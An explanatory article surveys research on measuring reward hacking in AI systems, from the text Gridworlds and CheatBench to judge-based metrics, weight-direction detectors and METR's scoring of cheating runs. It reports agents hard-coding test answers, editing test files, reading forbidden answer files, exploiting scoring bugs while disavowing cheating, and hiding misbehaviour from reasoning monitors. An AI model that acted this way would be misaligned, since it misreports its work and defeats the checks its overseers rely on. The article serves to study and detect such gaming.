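The held-out measure can be exact in a toy environment, as with the hidden performance functions of AI Safety Gridworlds. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) turned the small Gridworlds grids into text so that language models could play. In one game, a short route crosses a hazard, and crossing it lowers the visible reward only when a supervisor is present. GPT-5-mini averaged 28.09 points on the visible reward and 13.39 on the hidden one, out of about 40 possible on each. When the researchers trained smaller models on the visible reward, the gap widened. They think the models settled on a rewarding strategy before trying a safer one.

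The models were shown the grid and the possible actions but not the goal, so misunderstanding could explain some of the gap. In a game about completing laps of a track, telling Qwen3-235B-Instruct the goal raised its hidden score from −9.06 to 21.96, still far below the maximum of about 45. Misunderstanding can also produce a good hidden score. In a game that tests whether an agent avoids interruption, Qwen3-235B-Thinking had a hidden score of 41.27, about the maximum, because it mistook the interruption square for an object to collect and walked into it.

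Real tasks have no hidden performance function, so researchers have to approximate one. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compares three ways to catch programming agents that hard-code the answers to tests or edit the test files: extra tests that the agent never saw, a check for edited files, and a language model as judge. The judge was highly effective in clear cases, and the extra tests improved detection very little. *BAITBENCH* (2026) uses machine-learning tasks with a shortcut planted in the public data but absent from the held-out data. An agent that scores much higher on the public data than on the held-out data has probably used the shortcut.

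### Three measures based on a judge

*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies models that answer questions about pictures. Each model learned first from example answers and then through RL. The held-out measure, which the paper calls the oracle, is a much larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B. It scores answers from 0 to 10 and labels an answer as hacking if, for example, it doesn't address the question, refuses needlessly or relies on a stock phrase.

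Let y₀ be the answer to a question before RL and y₁ the answer afterwards, r the training reward and s the oracle's score. The three main measures are:

- reward hacking rate (RHR) = Pr(the oracle labels y₁ as hacking)
- reward-oracle gap (ROG) = average of s(y₁) − s(y₀)
- newly rewarded failure rate (NRFR) = Pr(the oracle labels y₁ as hacking | r(y₁) > r(y₀))

Here is an invented example with five questions:

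| Question | Training reward, before and after | Oracle's score, before and after | Hacking after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 3 | 7, 2 | Yes |
| 2 | 1, 3 | 6, 3 | Yes |
| 3 | 1, 2 | 5, 8 | No |
| 4 | 3, 3 | 2, 2 | Yes |
| 5 | 2, 2 | 7, 7 | No |

Three of the five answers are hacking, so the RHR is 60 per cent. The changes in the oracle's score are −5, −3, 3, 0 and 0, so the ROG is −1. The training reward rose on questions 1, 2 and 3, and two of those three answers are hacking, so the NRFR is 67 per cent. Question 4 raises the RHR but not the NRFR, because the model already gave a bad answer before RL and earned the same reward for it.

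Yao and colleagues found that the NRFR exceeded the RHR in several of their settings, and concluded that RL was creating new failures. The comparison shows that hacking was more common where the reward had risen, but not that the failures were new, because the NRFR doesn't measure whether y₀ was also hacking. Their rewards include a small penalty for each word, so a model that used to refuse a harmless question at length and now refuses it briefly would count as a newly rewarded failure. A negative ROG is better evidence because it compares the quality of the answers before and after RL.

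### Rewards for refusing, matching words and naming objects

In the main experiments, the model had to answer harmless questions and refuse dangerous ones. Yao and colleagues trained four sizes of Qwen3-VL, from 2 to 32 billion parameters, with three rewards. The outcome-only reward checks whether the response contains a refusal, such as "I cannot":

| | Dangerous question | Harmless question |
|---|---|---|
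| Refuse | +3 | −1.5 |
| Answer | −3 | +1.5 |

Suppose a model assigns probability p to a question being dangerous. Refusing then has an expected reward of 3p − 1.5(1 − p), and answering has the negative of that, so refusing is better whenever p is above one third. In the training set, 234 of the 649 questions were dangerous, or 36 per cent. A model that refused every question without looking at the picture would therefore average about 0.12 per question, and one that answered every question would average about −0.12. A model that refused exactly the dangerous questions would average about 2.04, even if its answers to the harmless ones were nonsense, because the reward does not depend on what an answer says.

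The answer-aware reward adds credit for words that also appear in a reference answer. The evidence-aware reward adds further credit for naming things in the picture, which a program checks against a prepared list. It also penalizes words found in neither the list nor the reference answer. The table shows the reward hacking rate on clearly harmless or clearly dangerous questions.

| Model size | Outcome only | Answer-aware | Evidence-aware |
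|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6% | 25.5% | 27.7% |
| 4 billion | 33.2% | 16.6% | 20.0% |
| 8 billion | 19.1% | 14.5% | 17.2% |
| 32 billion | 18.3% | 11.9% | 14.1% |

The answer-aware reward, which credits the right words, raised average answer quality at every model size. It also changed the scores for refusing, but this only moved the break-even point for refusing from 33 to 36 per cent, so the improvement probably came from that credit. Even the largest model still gave a worse answer than before RL on 26.4 per cent of the questions with this reward, compared with 54.9 per cent with the outcome-only reward.

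Rewarding visual evidence made hacking more common at all four sizes. Under that reward's formula, a model can score higher by padding its response. Suppose the list for a picture has 20 words, and a response has ten meaningful words, five from the reference answer and five that nothing supports. The penalty for unsupported words depends on their share of the response, and here it is 0.8. If the model adds ten words from the list, that share halves and the penalty falls to 0.4. The model also gains an evidence bonus of 0.53 and loses 0.1 for length. Its reward rises by 0.83, although the response still contains the same unsupported claims.

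The increases are small, between 2.2 and 3.4 percentage points, or roughly 7 to 11 of the 320 test questions. They appear at every size, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

When a judge model checked the evidence instead of a word list, the rate fell from 10.0 to 8.5 per cent. Yao and colleagues conclude that evidence helps only if the check is reliable. But this test used questions about charts, so the task changed along with the checker. The training judge was also the same model as the oracle, so some of the improvement may come from learning what that model scores highly.

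Yao and colleagues also tested an extreme reward, which gave 5 points for one exact refusal phrase and between −1 and 1 for anything else, less a deduction for long responses. GRPO had reward hacking rates of 48 to 53 per cent. The rates were 67 to 68 per cent for RLOO, an algorithm that compares each response with the average of the others. They therefore call GRPO the safer choice when a reward is unreliable. But on the smallest model GRPO was also the slowest to raise the reward, so part of its resistance may be due to slower learning.

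### Detectors that need no full oracle

A capable judge is expensive, and there may be none that designers can trust on hard tasks. Some detectors look for a change in the model instead of grading its answers.

Pan and colleagues proposed comparing a new policy with one that people already trust. A detector measures how differently the two policies act in the same situations. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the trusted policy in the highway simulation merges in 90 per cent of situations and a larger network merges in only 20 per cent. That difference would give designers a reason to inspect the larger network, even if its proxy reward is excellent. They don't need to know the true reward, but they do need a trustworthy policy for the same task. The detector will also flag an agent that has found a better way to drive, and it may miss one that differs only in a few rare but dangerous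 situations.

Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, look for a change in the model's parameters. For each weight matrix, they subtract the starting values from the values at step t:

ΔWₜ = Wₜ − W₀

Singular value decomposition, a standard technique, splits this change into separate directions and ranks them by size. Deng and colleagues take the largest output direction at step t, uₜ, and calculate the cosine similarity between u₂₀ and u₈₀. A value of 1 means that the matrix's main direction of change was the same at step 80 as at step 20. In two dimensions, for example, a turn of about 37 degrees, from (1, 0) to (0.8, 0.6), gives a value of 0.8.

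In one experiment, a 3-billion-parameter model was trained on mathematics problems with a loophole that let it earn reward without solving them. The average similarity was around 0.8 for nearly every type of weight matrix in a clean run. In a run with reward hacking, the average was about 0.2 lower, and similarity fell below 0.1 in some layers.

This is early evidence from one small model and one loophole. The measure may come too late to be a warning, because in ordinary training the reward was already near its maximum, about 0.9, after about 50 steps, well before the second checkpoint. Like the drift probes that Li and colleagues used to choose an anchor reward, the measure shows that a model has changed but not whether it has become worse. A model might change direction for a good reason, such as learning a new method.

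Restricting how RL can change a model's parameters gives stronger evidence that the direction of change matters. Deng and colleagues trained the model briefly on clean examples, recorded the main directions in which its parameters changed, and then allowed RL to move them only along those directions. With ordinary RL, the true reward, measured without the loophole, peaked at 0.505 and fell to zero by the end of the second pass through the data. When RL was limited to ten directions, the true reward peaked at 0.541 and was still 0.510 at the same point. The method delays hacking but requires clean examples.

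*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* plants a known bias in the judge, which also removes the need for a second judge. If the judge gave extra credit for a certain phrase, researchers could count how often the model used that phrase as training went on. Such a test shows how readily a training method leads the model to exploit the planted bias, but not what other biases the judge has.

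Adding a detector's verdict to the reward can teach a model to conceal the behaviour the detector is meant to catch. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports this effect for penalties on a model's written reasoning.

### Tests of finished models

People outside an AI company usually cannot see its training rewards, so they test the finished model. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) puts agents in situations where they could cheat. Each task's context or instructions make clear that the agent should do the work honestly. The task also contains a clue to a forbidden source of help and defines which action counts as cheating. In one task, the agent must use what a photograph shows to work out where it was taken. The image file's metadata names another file that holds the coordinates. The agent may notice the name, but trying to read that file counts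 as cheating, even if the attempt fails.

The benchmark covers ten categories, including mathematical research, creative writing and board games. An agent's overall score is the average of its ten category scores. In nine categories, the score is the share of attempts or tasks in which the agent cheated. The tenth measures how far an agent shifts a forecast towards the user's opinion. Overall scores ranged from 11.2 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9 per cent for xAI's Grok 4.7.

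The rates behind these averages varied widely between tasks. Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in every knowledge-work task but in only 2 per cent of the board games. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 62 per cent of the mathematics tasks, and excluding that category would halve its average to about 5.6 per cent.

Honest work cannot succeed in some CheatBench tasks. In one, agents count the pieces of a jigsaw puzzle by eye, but the checker rejects the true count and accepts only a planted number. In another, every valid drawing stays in sixth place regardless of quality. CheatBench therefore shows how agents behave when honest effort keeps failing, and they may cheat at a different rate in ordinary work.

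Small changes to a test also had large effects:

| Change | Agent | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding an instruction to do its own work | GPT-6 Astra | 47.4% | 4.2% |
| Adding an instruction to do its own work | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 74.9% | 79.6% |
| Replacing the developer's agent software with a general one | Muse Spark 1.3 | 41.6% | 96.6% |
| Asking for chess ability against "other players", not the best chess programs | GPT-6 Astra | 90% | 15% |

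The last row comes from a separate chess test with only 20 games per version. Phan and colleagues changed the sentence because no agent can beat the best chess programs by its own play, so the original request left it unclear what the agent should do. They prefer to leave the ban on cheating implicit in most of their tasks, since people seldom list every forbidden method when they assign work. A developer who can add a sentence to the instructions would still want to know both rates.

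On matched tasks, the older GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found fewer of the clues than newer agents and cheated less often after finding one. But it is still unclear whether more capable models game their objectives more. Yao and colleagues' larger models hacked less under the same reward, while Pan and colleagues' larger networks often did worse on the true reward. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), also describes the results as mixed.

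### Why the rates differ

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan (2026) launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which includes reward hacking among 17 benchmarks. It announced rates between 0.7 and 9.5 per cent for the best models, all from Anthropic and OpenAI. The news site Fakti gives rates for individual models across 25 test scenarios, from 0.8 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. (One failure in 25 single attempts would be 4 per cent, so Gray Swan must have run the scenarios repeatedly or allowed partial scores.) Three of the models also took part in CheatBench:

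| Model | CheatBench | Hazard Tracker |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11.2% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75% | 62.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 77.9% | 50.9% |

Claude Opus 5.5 has a far lower rate than the other two models on both tests, but the tests rank those two in opposite order. All three rates are lower on the tracker, perhaps partly because the definitions differ. Gray Swan defines reward hacking as getting a favourable result without completing the intended task, while CheatBench also counts an agent that reads a forbidden file and gains nothing from it. Wording and software affect the rates within CheatBench enough that two tests could differ this much even with the same definition. A third test, *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, offers shortcuts such as skipping a verification step, and found rates of only 0 to 13.9 per cent among 13 earlier models.

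These rates don't show which training term is at fault. An agent that opens an answer file may have learned to do so because training rewarded correct answers however it got them, because a reward for speed discouraged long attempts, or because a judge never checked its methods. It might also have learned to do it before RL began. To tell these explanations apart, a developer would have to train copies of the model from the same starting point, change one term at a time and test each copy. Yao and colleagues came close to this with their three rewards, though they changed more than one term at some steps. A company could run this experiment on its own models, but an outside tester who has only the finished model cannot.

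### When cheating distorts a measure of ability

Gaming also affects tests that were not designed to measure it. The research organisation METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that got impossibly high scores by exploiting bugs in the scoring code. The models could identify this as behaviour that users did not want, and they disavowed cheating when asked about it.

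METR then has to decide how to score such a run. In an invented example, a model makes ten attempts at tasks of a certain length, with four honest successes, three failures and three cheats. Its success rate is 40 per cent if METR counts the cheats as failures, 57 per cent if it leaves them out, and 70 per cent if it counts them as successes. Only the first method puts the tasks beyond the model's time horizon.

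METR's June 2026 estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored cheating. Counting cheats as failures may underestimate the model, since it might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Counting them as successes credits it with work it did not do.
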